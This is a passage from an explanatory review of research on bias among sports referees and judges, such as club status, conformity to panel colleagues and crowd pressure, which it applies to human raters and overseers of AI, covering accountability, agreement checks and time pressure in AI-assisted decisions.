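Békés and colleagues then asked whether the bias depended on which club was at home. When one of the league's top six clubs hosted, referees added about 23 seconds more if it was losing than if it was winning. For other hosts, the difference was 11 seconds. Their estimates also varied with the opponent.

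| Home team and visitors | Estimated home bias |
|---|---|
| First-placed club hosts last-placed club | 29.5 seconds |
| Two equally ranked clubs | 14 seconds |
| Last-placed club hosts first-placed club | −1 second |

Békés and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured a club's standing by its revenue, its players' market value, or its Elo rating (a score based on past results) instead of its league position. With each measure, the favoured home teams gained 11 to 13 seconds more than the others. The estimated top-six advantage was also in the same direction in all five leagues, although it was too imprecise to confirm in every league separately.

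In the middle row of the table, the two clubs have equal status, yet the home side still gains 14 seconds. Status seems to add to this gain when the host is stronger and to cancel it when the visitors are stronger. Differences in status can therefore explain why the bias varies, but not why a club gets help at home against an equal. That help must come from something else about playing at home, which could be the crowd, the hospitality or a remaining difference in how the teams play.

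The estimates behind the status result combine matches with and without spectators, and almost nine in ten matches had spectators. They therefore do not show whether top clubs kept their extra advantage in empty stadiums. Referees may respond to a famous club mainly when its large crowd is there.

The other concern is that a weak team unexpectedly ahead at a top club has a lot to protect and may waste more time than usual. The model adjusts for time out of play, but only by about 18 seconds of added time for every extra 100 seconds, because most such pauses are a normal part of the game. So a referee who correctly added back every second of deliberate delay would look biased.

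Other researchers have found signs that referees favour leading clubs in decisions besides added time. In *Favoritism towards High-Status Clubs*, Bose, Feess and Mueller (2022) studied Germany's top league. They measured status by a club's position in the all-time table, which changes so slowly that a famous club keeps its rank through a bad season. This measure isolates prestige better than the current table does.

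Bose and colleagues also classified each decision as correct, a wrongful punishment or a wrongful acquittal. This avoids a problem with counting penalties or cards, because a strong team that attacks more may earn more favourable decisions but should not get more favourable mistakes. According to Békés and colleagues, Erikstad and Johansen (2020) had a panel of experts judge possible penalties in Norway and found that the top two clubs were more likely to be given one.

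The practical value of the extra time is small. Békés and colleagues estimate that it is worth almost 0.4 league points a season to an influential club, or more than $2.5 million to a club that spends like Manchester United. They multiply the effect in one match by all 38 matches in a season. But a club plays only 19 of those at home, and on average about seven of the home matches have a one-goal margin after 90 minutes. Counting only those seven gives less than a tenth of a point a season.

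### How a club might influence a referee

Békés and colleagues suggest several ways a club could pressure a referee even when the stands are empty. Referees often spend the whole match day at the home club's premises, where its staff look after them, and gifts are not uncommon. During the match, famous players and managers confront them at close range. Afterwards, a mistake may bring massive media coverage if it hurt a top club but go unnoticed if it hurt a small one.

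They did not test these explanations directly. They had no measure of hospitality, arguments on the pitch or press coverage, and they left the influence of star players to future research. The pattern in the table only partly helps to choose between the explanations. Hospitality could explain why home teams benefit, but it explains the advantage of top clubs only if they are also better hosts. Fear of bad publicity could explain why a weak club gets no help against a strong visitor, since the strong club's complaints make headlines wherever it plays, but it does not explain the 14-second difference in matches between equals.

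Publicity also makes it hard to separate the effect of a club's status from the effect of its audience. During the pandemic, supporters of big clubs kept watching on television, and journalists kept writing about referees' mistakes. A closed-door match therefore removes the people who react on the spot, but not those who will learn of the decision later.

Self-interest would be a simpler explanation, but the evidence doesn't support it. Top clubs play in the Champions League and Europa League, the most prestigious matches a club referee can get, and they have some informal influence over UEFA, which runs both competitions, so referees might favour them in the hope of being chosen. Békés and colleagues found no link between referees' home bias in one season and their chance of working in those competitions in the next. An extra 10 seconds of bias went with a rise of only about 0.1 percentage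 points in the chance of an appointment.

This counts against a strong career motive, but the test is weaker than it looks. The average referee handled only about seven one-goal matches a season, and added time varies a lot for ordinary reasons, so a referee's measured bias in one season is mostly noise. That noise would hide a modest link between bias and later appointments. The test also leaves out other possible rewards, such as better matches in the domestic league.

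### Basketball's reviewed calls

Researchers can identify mistakes more directly in basketball. The NBA, North America's top professional league, publishes reviews of the last two minutes of close games. League officials mark each call as correct or incorrect and list violations that the referees missed, so researchers do not have to guess what a neutral referee would have done.

Two researchers drew different conclusions from such late-game decisions. According to Békés and colleagues, Gong (2022) compared how often referees made mistakes against home players and against visitors. Empty arenas made no difference, but Gong found no home bias before the pandemic, so there was no bias for the crowd's absence to remove.

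In *Implicit Biases in Refereeing*, Pelechrinis (2022) did find a home bias. Pelechrinis counted the mistakes that helped the home team, subtracted those that hurt it, and compared the result with simulations in which referees made each kind of mistake at its usual rate regardless of team. Over the 2015 to 2019 seasons, home teams came out about 142 decisions better than in the simulations. Over the 2020 to 2022 seasons, the difference was only about 9, which could easily be chance.

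An advantage of 142 decisions is about 28 a season across the whole league. A bias that small could easily appear in one analysis and not another, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

The disappearance of the bias is weak evidence about crowds, because Pelechrinis grouped the games by season, not attendance. The later group includes games played in front of spectators, both in the 2019–20 season before the pandemic and in the 2021–22 season. The league also introduced the coach's challenge in 2019–20, which lets a coach demand a review of one call per game. Pelechrinis leaves open whether empty arenas caused the change or whether it is part of a longer trend.

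These data offer little support for favouritism towards powerful clubs. A few teams did better or worse than expected, but no more than chance could explain, and two of the most famous, the Los Angeles Lakers and New York Knicks, came out slightly behind. However, of the 106 players with enough calls to study, 12 gained significantly more than the simulations predicted, when chance alone would produce about five. Most of the 12 were stars, such as Dwyane Wade and Chris Paul. But other stars, including LeBron James and Kevin Durant, did no better than expected, and Pelechrinis is reluctant to attribute the gains to fame.

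### Crowds, status and the kind of call

The evidence that the crowd causes the bias is strongest for fouls and cards. Nevill and colleagues changed only the noise, and the balance of cards in closed-door matches before and during the pandemic shifted in the direction their experiment would predict. For added time, the crowd could account for anywhere from none to most of the bias. Timing might explain any such difference. A referee decides on a card within seconds of a tackle, while the crowd is still shouting about it, but decides added time by looking back over a whole half. None of the studies described here tested this explanation.

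The evidence that successful football clubs get more favourable added time is fairly strong, because the result holds for several measures of success. The reason is much less clear. Referees may be deferring to these clubs or avoiding the media coverage that follows a mistake against them, or they may partly be giving back time that weaker opponents have wasted.

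## Do judges bend towards their own colleagues?

Crowds and powerful clubs influence referees, and officials who work together can also influence one another. Gymnastics, rope skipping and other aesthetic sports use panels of judges who all score the same performance. Several of these sports have used open feedback, in which each judge learns the others' scores after every performance, before rating the next one.

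The feedback comes too late for a judge to copy a colleague's score for the same performance. But a judge who marked one routine half a point below everyone else may mark the next one more generously.

### Switching feedback on and off

Boen, Vanden Auweele and colleagues (2006), in *The impact of open feedback on conformity among judges in rope skipping*, tested whether judges conform to their colleagues. They randomly divided 27 certified judges into panels of up to five. Every panel rated the same 30 videotaped performances, 15 in each of two phases. The researchers gave some panels feedback in both phases, some in neither, and others in only one.

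In the first phase, judges who received feedback gave more similar scores than judges who did not. The second phase tested whether this influence was informational or normative. Judges who had learned from their colleagues' scores should keep applying what they had learned after the feedback stopped. Judges who only wanted to avoid standing out would have no reason to conform once their colleagues could no longer see their scores.

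The rope-skipping judges stopped conforming when the feedback stopped, so Boen and colleagues concluded that the influence was normative.

Boen and a partly different team then repeated the experiment in women's gymnastics and reached the opposite conclusion about the cause. In *Open feedback in gymnastic judging causes conformity bias based on informational influencing* (2008), 23 certified Flemish judges scored 30 videotaped vaults. Feedback again made the scores within a panel more similar, but this time the effect lasted after the feedback ended. The researchers inferred that the judges were unsure of the correct scores and had learned from each other. Earlier research in synchronised swimming had also found that conformity outlasted the feedback.

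Vaults are hard to score. Bučar Pajek, Čuk and colleagues (2013), in *Is the Quality of Judging in Women Artistic Gymnastics Equivalent*, note that an average vault takes less than five seconds, during which judges must look for up to 22 possible deductions. A judge who can't see everything has a good reason to learn from colleagues. However, Deutsch and Gerard proposed that uncertainty makes people more open to both kinds of influence, so uncertainty does not fully explain why the two sports differed.

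The test is also not decisive, especially when judges stop conforming once they can no longer see colleagues' scores. A strict judge may use those scores to correct for being too strict, then drift back without them. That would look like normative influence even if the judge never worried about standing out. A judge who began giving middling scores to avoid attention might continue out of habit, which would look like informational influence.

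Both experiments were small, with 27 and 23 judges. With up to five judges on a panel, that may mean only six panels in one and five in the other, spread over four combinations of feedback. Judges on the same panel influence each other, so one unusual panel could change the result. The finding that feedback makes judges agree more is fairly credible because it appeared in several sports, but the explanations for it are much less certain.

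### Correcting a superior in judo

In aesthetic sports the judges on a panel have equal status, but judo judges used to work under a referee. Under rules the International Judo Federation (IJF) issued in December 2009, the referee conducted the contest while two judges sat at opposite corners of the mat. The referee announced a score first, and judges who disagreed had to correct it in public.

*Judges in judo conform to the referee* (2013) found that judges deferred to the referee, at least somewhat. Twenty certified Flemish judges scored two sets of 11 ambiguous video sequences, knowing the referee's scores for one set but not for the other. When they knew the referee's scores, their own differed from them less often, by at least 10% in both sets.

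Even slight deference can matter when it takes more than one person to overrule a superior. Suppose two judges must both object to overturn a referee's decision, and each would object to a certain doubtful decision half the time. If they judge independently, both will object 25% of the time. If knowing the referee's score makes each object 10% less often, or 45% of the time, both will object only about 20% of the time.

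The experiment does not show that the referee's status caused the deference, because it did not compare the referee with a colleague of equal rank. It also had no later phase without feedback, so it cannot show whether the judges feared contradicting the referee or trusted the referee's judgment. It does not show that they became less accurate either, since an experienced referee's opinion is useful evidence on an ambiguous throw. But the experiment may understate the problem, because contradicting a referee in a full arena is probably harder than disagreeing with a score on a video.

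An earlier conference summary of the experiment, *Corner referees in judo conform to the head referee* (2012), suggested giving every official an electronic device for entering a score without seeing the referee's. From 2013 the IJF instead put one referee on the mat and another at a video table, connected by radio. The Judo Federation of India's *New IJF Refereeing Rules* explains the change as a way to make refereeing clearer and more direct, and does not mention conformity.

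Under the IJF's current rules, supervisors watch replays and can intervene through the referee's headset. The people who check a decision are now senior to the referee, so they should find it easier to object. The referee may instead be reluctant to contradict them, but the judo experiment did not test this arrangement.

### Favouring a colleague's compatriots

All of these experiments used video, and no athlete's result depended on the scores. Studies of real competitions avoid these problems, but the cause is harder to identify.

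Wolframm (2023), in *Let Them Be the Judge of That*, analysed 510 scores from seven elite dressage competitions in 2022 and 2023. In dressage, judges score how well a horse and rider perform set movements. Judges gave riders from the same country as another judge on the panel scores that were 3.4 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the rider's world ranking, starting order and whether the competition was in the rider's home country. Wolframm calls this "patriotism by proxy" and suggests that judges see their colleagues, and by extension their colleagues' compatriots, as part of their own group.

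A simpler explanation, which Wolframm acknowledges, is that the countries that supply top judges also produce better riders. The results give this some support, because judges' own compatriots also gained 3.4 points, and both groups would gain about the same if riders from those countries were better. If judges were biased towards their own country and merely went along with their colleagues' biases, their own compatriots should gain more. Adjusting for world ranking does not rule out the simpler explanation, because ranking captures only part of a rider's ability.

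Wolframm replies that Sandberg (2018) found the same pattern in a much larger study of dressage. But few researchers have looked for it. Braeunig (2025) writes in *Breaking Down the Scoring* that only three studies have reported this kind of indirect national bias, including Sandberg's and Wolframm's.

Braeunig's definition of indirect bias also includes judges who adjust in the opposite direction. A judge who expects a colleague to favour a compatriot may give that athlete a lower score to compensate. If some judges go along with their colleagues and others compensate, the average effect could be close to zero even though many scores depend on who else is on the panel.

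### Why agreement is weak evidence of accuracy

When several people give similar scores, we can reasonably assume they are right if they judged separately, but much less so if they saw each other's scores.

Suppose a routine deserves 8.0. The table shows the scores five imperfect judges would give independently, and the scores they would give if the last four heard the first judge's score and moved three quarters of the way towards it (rounded to the nearest tenth).

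| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 | Highest minus lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring separately | 7.6 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 8.4 | 7.7 | 0.8 | 7.98 |
| Following judge 1 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 7.70 |

The second panel's average is wrong by 0.30, compared with 0.02 for the first panel, yet someone who saw only the scores would probably trust the second panel more because its judges almost agree. When the judges scored separately, some were too high and others too low, so their errors mostly cancelled. Following judge 1 led them to repeat that judge's error.

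Following another judge makes the panel less accurate on average, although it would have helped in this example if Judge 1 had been exactly right instead of unusually harsh. Let σ (sigma) be one judge's typical error, measured as a standard deviation, and suppose the judges' initial errors are independent.

- If five judges score separately, the typical error of their average is σ/√5, or about 0.45σ.
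- If four of them move three quarters of the way towards judge 1, that judge's error counts for (1 + 4 × 0.75)/5 = 0.8 of the average. Each of the other judges' errors counts for only 0.25/5 = 0.05. The typical error of the average is √(0.8² + 4 × 0.05²) × σ, or about 0.81σ.

The differences between the judges' scores shrink by three quarters, but the typical error of their average score nearly doubles. Together, the five judges are then about as accurate as one and a half judges scoring separately.

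This example is more like judo, where judges heard the referee's score before deciding, than like open feedback. Under open feedback, judges are more likely to converge on how strict to be. That may do little harm, because a panel that becomes uniformly stricter takes the same amount off every later performer's score. Convergence is unfair mainly if the standard changes during the competition, because early and late performers are then judged differently.

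Seeing other people's answers can also make a group more accurate, but the evidence is mixed. In Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), 144 people answered factual questions and could revise their answers over five rounds. Those who saw the others' answers converged and became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) questions this result, citing earlier work by Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) in which people gave better estimates after seeing summaries of others' estimates or their arguments. If people converge whether or not they become more accurate, their convergence is weak evidence of accuracy.

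Scoring separately does not guarantee accuracy either. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* gives two standard conditions for a group's average to be reliable. Individual errors must not be positively correlated, and people must be right on average. Judges who never see each other's scores can still fail both conditions if, for example, they all expect too much of a famous gymnast.

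Since 2009, the rules of women's gymnastics have prevented judges from seeing their colleagues' scores, although they still see the panel's final score for execution. Bučar Pajek and colleagues found that most correlations between judges' scores at the 2011 European Championships were above 0.8. This agreement is better evidence of accuracy than it would be if the judges could see each other's scores. However, the researchers point out that there is no gold standard to check the scores against, so the judges could still have made the same mistakes.

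Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. If two judges score the same performance differently, at least one is wrong, unless the difference is a matter of taste. At the 2024 Olympics, nine judges compared pairs of athletes in breaking, a competitive form of hip-hop dance. Braeunig found only low to moderate agreement between them, so a single judge's score was not very reliable. If the judges had seen each other's scores, they might have agreed more without becoming more reliable.

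Sports federations may also reward conformity when they treat disagreement as a sign of bad judging. *Judging the Judges* (2018) describes a method for the International Gymnastics Federation that flags scores unusually far from a control score, allowing for each judge's usual precision. It warns that a flagged judge may simply disagree with colleagues who are wrong. Large disagreements within a panel also lead to video reviews after the competition. A panel whose members all make the same mistake is therefore less likely to face a review, and a judge who worries about being flagged has a reason to stay close to the others. AI raters would have the same reason if their pay or access to work depended on how often they agreed with other raters.

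## What does an audience do to people who judge AI?

A gymnastics judge works in front of a panel and a crowd. An AI overseer can have several audiences that want different things. A manager who reads the log afterwards may want few accidents, or few delays. The user of an AI agent wants an answer soon. Other raters become an audience when a company compares everyone's scores. At a live demonstration, the public watches a tester stop the system or fail to. On a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers, anyone can read the ranking.

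Few of these people shout, but the overseer may have to answer to them. Psychologists call this accountability, which means that people expect to justify a judgement to someone who may evaluate them for it.

### When having to justify a judgement helps

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when having to explain a judgement to others reduces a bias, has no effect or makes the bias worse. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said accountability helps when people expect to answer to someone they respect, don't know that person's views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

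Tetlock's explanation is that people avoid unnecessary mental effort. If they know what the audience thinks, it is easiest to agree. If they don't know, they have to consider what a critic might object to, which makes them look at more sides of the question. Once they have committed to an answer, they put their effort into defending it.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested these predictions on 325 people, who gave their opinions on four political issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. The researchers promised some people anonymity. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. The researchers told some of this second group that the other participant was consistently liberal, told some that the participant was consistently conservative,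 and gave the rest no description.

Some participants listed their thoughts before stating their opinions, and others afterwards. Coders rated the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who saw only one side of an issue scored 1, and someone who saw two sides without connecting them scored 3.

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts listed first | Opinion, thoughts listed first (7 = most liberal) | Complexity, opinion stated first |
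|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 4.80 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 4.68 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 5.49 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 4.37 | 1.47 |

People who listed their thoughts before stating their opinions thought in more complex ways when they didn't know the audience's views, and their opinions hardly shifted. A liberal or conservative audience pulled their opinions towards its side. People who stated their opinions first had simpler thoughts when they were held accountable, as if they were collecting arguments for a position they now had to defend.

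The people who stated their opinions first did not clearly shift towards the audience, though the researchers had expected conformity to be nearly automatic. Conformity seems to have required some thought. People may have imagined how the listener saw the issue and partly adopted that view.

Political opinions have no correct answer, so the experiment shows more complex thinking rather than better judgement. Tetlock and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which accountable people were less overconfident and less attached to their first impressions. But accountability can also make professionals conform. In Brown's *Do the Right Thing* (1999), advertising agency staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to, instead of the most accurate information.

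Many AI overseers know what their audience wants. A tester whose employer has announced a launch date is in much the same position as a study participant who is about to meet a liberal. The order of the work may matter too. Contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily both rate and critique replies, and a contractor who picks the score first may write the critique to defend it.

### Being watched while using AI

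The best evidence involving AI comes from people who received its help, not from people whose job was to check it. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers through Upwork to sort blurred images into 16 categories, such as bears and ovens. For each of 50 images, workers chose a category and then saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85% of the time. If the recommendation differed from their choice, they could keep their answer or switch.

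A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and a higher score improved their chance of a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw only accuracy for a randomly chosen third of the workers, and for the rest also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The workers knew what the specialist would see and that the specialist had instructions to consider only how accurate they would be in future.

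Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their use of the AI was private and 26.2% when it was visible. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, or one to two extra mistakes over the 50 images. Workers with an audience spent about 10% longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. Being watched raised their threshold for accepting the AI's answer but didn't make them better at telling when it was right.

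Almog explains this with a threshold model much like the one for referees. Let p be the worker's confidence in the first answer and κ (kappa) the probability that the AI is right. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches when p < κ. If the worker expects the evaluator to mark down each switch by an amount worth λ (lambda) in accuracy, the rule becomes:

p < κ − λ

Suppose κ is 0.85 and λ is 0.10. A worker who is 80% sure of the first answer will keep it, even though the AI's answer is more likely to be right. A worker who is only 40% sure will still switch, so the audience again affects only the doubtful cases.

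The workers' fear was realistic. When Almog later had some of them evaluate one another, they treated three extra switches as slightly worse than one wrong answer, even though part of their pay depended on a matched partner's accuracy. Telling workers that the specialist already knew of their good record didn't reduce the effect of being watched.

The effect can occur even when people don't risk losing work. In a separate experiment, Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, gave the same task to 220 people, who all had to join a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus. The bonus depended only on whether one randomly selected answer was correct. Half of the participants expected the caller to also compare their use of the AI with the average. That group used the AI 4.5 percentage points less and was 2.7 points less accurate. The comparison didn't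 affect their pay, so the most likely explanation is that they wanted to look good to a near-stranger, which would be normative influence.

The video-call result also complicates Tetlock's advice about unknown audiences. The instructions described the review of AI use neutrally, yet people moved in one direction, apparently because they guessed what the caller would think. An audience that doesn't state its views may still cause conformity if people think they can guess them.

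In both experiments, the reluctance to use AI was harmful because the AI was good. The Upwork workers would have been more accurate if they had always taken its answer. If the AI had been worse than the workers, the same reluctance could have protected them from over-reliance, which is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong and you could have known that.

An audience can also push people towards an algorithm. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked people to estimate the value of a house and then revise the estimate after advice from an algorithm or a human estate agent. Some were deciding whether to sell, while others had to report the value on a loan application. When participants had no information about the adviser's accuracy, they relied on the algorithm more for the loan application than for the sale.

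The researchers had not predicted this, but they suggest that people turn to an algorithm when they want to look objective. In a follow-up experiment, people aiming for objectivity preferred the algorithm more strongly than people aiming for accuracy. The main comparison is harder to interpret, because having an audience is not the only difference between a loan applicant and a seller. Almog also cites Albright (2024), who found evidence that algorithmic recommendations may protect judges from criticism when they make visible mistakes. Whether an audience increases or decreases reliance on AI probably depends on what people think the audience respects.

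In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) had 40 people manage resources alongside an AI agent. The half who expected to justify their strategy took longer and scored worse, but they shared more and their AI partners scored better. The study is weak evidence about oversight because it was small and participants cooperated with the AI instead of checking it. León and colleagues note that earlier researchers found that accountability reduced biases in people who use automated technology, so its effects are not always bad.

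No published experiment appears to have tested whether people rate chatbot replies or approve an agent's commands differently when they expect to have to justify their decisions.

### Other raters as an audience

Companies that buy ratings can check whether raters are paying attention by comparing their answers with an expert's, with the consensus of other raters, or with answers the company has set in advance. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe expert checks as the industry's usual method. They point out that a choice between two AI replies often has no true answer, because careful people can legitimately prefer different replies.

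If pay or future work depends on agreement, the other raters become an audience even though they never see the rater's answers.

Liu and colleagues model a careful rater's choice as a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. Suppose 70% of careful people prefer reply A to reply B, and the company checks each rater against one randomly chosen careful colleague.

| What the rater does | Chance of agreeing with the colleague |
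|---|---|
| Honestly chooses A | 70% |
| Honestly chooses B | 30% |
| Flips a coin | 50% |
| Guesses what most people prefer | 70% |

If 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30% prefer B, an honest rater who prefers B will agree with a colleague 30% of the time, while someone who flips a coin will agree 50% of the time. Over many such pairs, a careful rater with typical tastes would agree with colleagues 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, only 8 points more often than the coin-flipper. A rater who always guesses the majority's choice would agree 70% of the time. If every rater guessed the majority's choice correctly, they would always agree, and the company would no longer learn that 30% of people prefer B.

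Agreement is a better measure when questions have right answers. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, by Horton, Chen and Shaw (2011), compared 14 ways of motivating online workers on a task that did not involve AI outputs. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), a financial penalty for disagreeing with others was one of the two most effective, while social and psychological incentives, including a warning that someone would review the answers, had no measurable effect. This seems to conflict with Almog's results, but a general warning may matter less than being told that a real person will examine a specific aspect of the work.

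Questions with preset answers can also identify good raters. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a test in which 90 people chose between replies and earned a bonus if they matched every preset answer. Those who did were more accurate on the remaining questions, but this doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful. On matters of taste, such as whether a reply is "appropriately warm", preset answers also show raters what their employer likes. The employer then becomes an audience with known views, and people in Tetlock's experiment conformed to such audiences.

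Researchers sometimes drop raters who disagree with the others. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people compare 120 pairs of AI answers. One of them agreed with the other five less than those five agreed among themselves (0.49 against 0.56), so the researchers excluded that person and scored AI judges against the judgments of the remaining five. The five still agreed only moderately, mostly because some called a tie where others chose a winner. The excluded person may have been careless or may have had different tastes, and a low agreement score doesn't show which.

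Which raters are excluded can change the result. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from the kind of data developers use to train models on human feedback. For 18.6% of prompts, this reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. They argue that raters often have no settled preference and construct one on the spot from cues in the situation. They did not study audiences, but Deutsch and Gerard found that people conformed more when they were less sure of their own judgement. If raters do lack settled preferences, they should therefore be easy to influence.

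Adding more raters does not correct a bias they all share. Faltings, Jurca and colleagues made this point about online work in general in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, and found that a different bonus scheme could correct such biases.

### Visible votes and popular models

No published study seems to have measured how AI raters respond when they can see other people's votes or a model's popularity. The closest evidence comes from the line-judging and panel experiments, in which people moved towards answers they had seen. A visible vote count could have both informational and normative influence on raters, and a famous model's name might sway them much as a famous club's name can sway referees.

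The six raters in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* did not know which model had written each answer. This prevents a model's reputation from affecting the ratings, but it also means the ratings cannot show how large that effect would have been. Researchers could measure the effect by showing the models' names or vote counts to a random half of the raters and comparing their choices with the other half's.

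### Audiences that can check the decision

Some audiences want a particular result, and some can find out whether the decision was right. *Judging under Public Pressure* (Cohen, Neeman and Auferoth, 2024) compares decisions by referees in Germany's top football league that differ in how easily an audience can check them. Home crowds biased the referees' yellow cards, which depend heavily on judgement, but not their decisions about goals and penalties, where television often shows whether the referee was wrong. The division is not perfect, since many penalties are also matters of judgement.

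The bias in yellow cards grew after a referee made a clear mistake against the home team, especially if the mistake hurt the team badly. Cohen and colleagues suggest that referees then see the crowd's anger as reasonable. The 2021 version of *Judging Under Public Pressure* adds that video review reduced referees' errors but did not change the number of yellow cards, and that the home bias in cards disappeared in empty stadiums. Changes in how the teams played may explain part of that disappearance, as with other matches from the early months of the pandemic.

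Evidence from real courts is harder to interpret. Almog cites Angelova and colleagues (2024), who found that judges used algorithmic recommendations differently when they faced more public scrutiny. But the scrutiny increased around re-election, when the judges also had more to lose.

If the pattern in football holds for AI oversight, an audience will influence a rater's score for warmth more than an operator's answer to a factual question that investigators can check later.

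## What do deadlines do to people who judge AI?

A deadline can apply to one decision, to a shift or to a product launch. Some raters have a timer on every task. A pathologist or a passport officer has a number of cases to get through in a shift. A pre-release tester works toward the date the company wants to ship.

A timer stops the overseer from spending longer on a hard case, while a quota allows it but leaves less time for other cases. A launch date limits how much anyone can test, and it also makes serious faults harder to report, because one found the day before may delay the product. Timers therefore seem most likely to reduce sensitivity, while a launch date may also raise the threshold for reporting a problem.

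Sport provides little direct evidence about time pressure. Referees nearly always decide quickly, so researchers have no unhurried matches for comparison. The extra minutes that referees add to second halves aren't caused by a lack of time to decide. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people get advice from an AI and have limited time to decide.

### A bonus, a penalty and a timer

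In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The task is hard, and people typically score about 55%. For each of 24 reviews, workers gave an answer, saw an AI's advice, and then confirmed or changed their answer. Half of the advice was wrong by design.

Every worker did eight reviews under each of three conditions:

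- **Bonus:** $0.50 for each correct answer.
- **Penalty:** the same bonus, but a loss of $0.80 for each wrong answer.
- **Time limit:** the bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds.

Some workers saw only the AI's verdict. Others also saw either the words that had influenced it or a short explanation written by ChatGPT.

People rely on AI advice appropriately when they switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and keep a right answer when the AI is wrong. The time limit made workers worse at keeping right answers when the AI was wrong. It also made workers who saw either kind of explanation less likely to switch when they should have.

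The penalty had mixed effects, though Haduong and Smith had expected it to improve reliance in general. Workers spent 40% longer on their first answers and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. Those who saw highlighted words became more likely to take good advice and no more likely to take bad advice. Those who saw ChatGPT's explanations became 5% worse at taking good advice and 8% worse at rejecting bad advice.

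The researchers think the time limit made people rely on the AI, and one worker said the same. But someone who accepts more advice overall should accept more good advice as well as more bad. If workers accepted less good advice and more bad, they had become worse at telling the two apart, which is a loss of sensitivity. The evidence for this is incomplete. Across the three conditions, pressure clearly weakened resistance to wrong advice, but its effect on taking correct advice could be chance. The analysis also appears to treat the conditions as steps on a single scale of pressure, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the time limit.

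Workers took about 20 seconds per review with the time limit and 30 seconds without it. They left a third of the permitted time unused, so the limit seems to have made them work faster than they had to.

### Time limits that did little harm

Experts may cope better with deadlines, especially when the AI is useful. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this alone, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. Half of the images in each round came with a 10-second countdown. The table shows how many percentage points the average estimate was from the true figure.

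| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The countdown made the specialists perform worse when they worked alone, though the effect barely reached statistical significance. When they had the AI's help, the countdown's effect was small enough to be chance. Hurried specialists with the AI did better than unhurried ones without it. Some of that improvement could be from practice, because the round with the AI always came second.

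Rosbach and colleagues also counted harmful switches, in which a specialist started on the correct side of a 25% cut-off for genetic testing and then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. But the specialists gave the AI's estimate more weight when hurried, with their average rising from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means copying it.

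The wrong estimates in those harmful switches were also off by more under the countdown, 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes over-reliance more severe. But with only 19 cases on each side and widely varying errors, a gap of 8 points could easily be chance. The increase in reliance is better established.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found much the same among 129 people without special training. Participants saw two faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and said whether they belonged to the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and gave their final answer.

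Before seeing the system's verdict, people were about 5 percentage points less accurate after a 2-second look than after a 10-second look. After they saw it, the gap was about 2 points (77.6% compared with 79.8%). People changed their answers more often after the short look (17.7% of cases compared with 14.8%), which helped them because the system was usually right.

Hurried people may also accept more of the system's mistakes. Hua and colleagues found no clear increase, but the system made only two mistakes per time limit, so their experiment was unlikely to detect one. On those trials, accuracy fell from first to final answer by 44% after a 2-second look and by 31% after a 10-second look. They had predicted a difference in this direction, and a larger experiment might confirm it.

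In both experiments, time pressure made people rely more on an AI that did better than they did when hurried. Relying more on an AI that did worse would do harm. This matters for oversight because an overseer is there to catch the AI's mistakes. At every time limit, people using the face recognition system were less accurate than the system alone. They overruled some of its correct answers and missed many of its mistakes.

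### When more time helps

The effect of time pressure also depends on whether people see the AI's answer before forming their own. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had 316 people choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by following sets of rules. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's recommendation first were quicker than the others and over-relied on it more. This pattern did not appear without time pressure.

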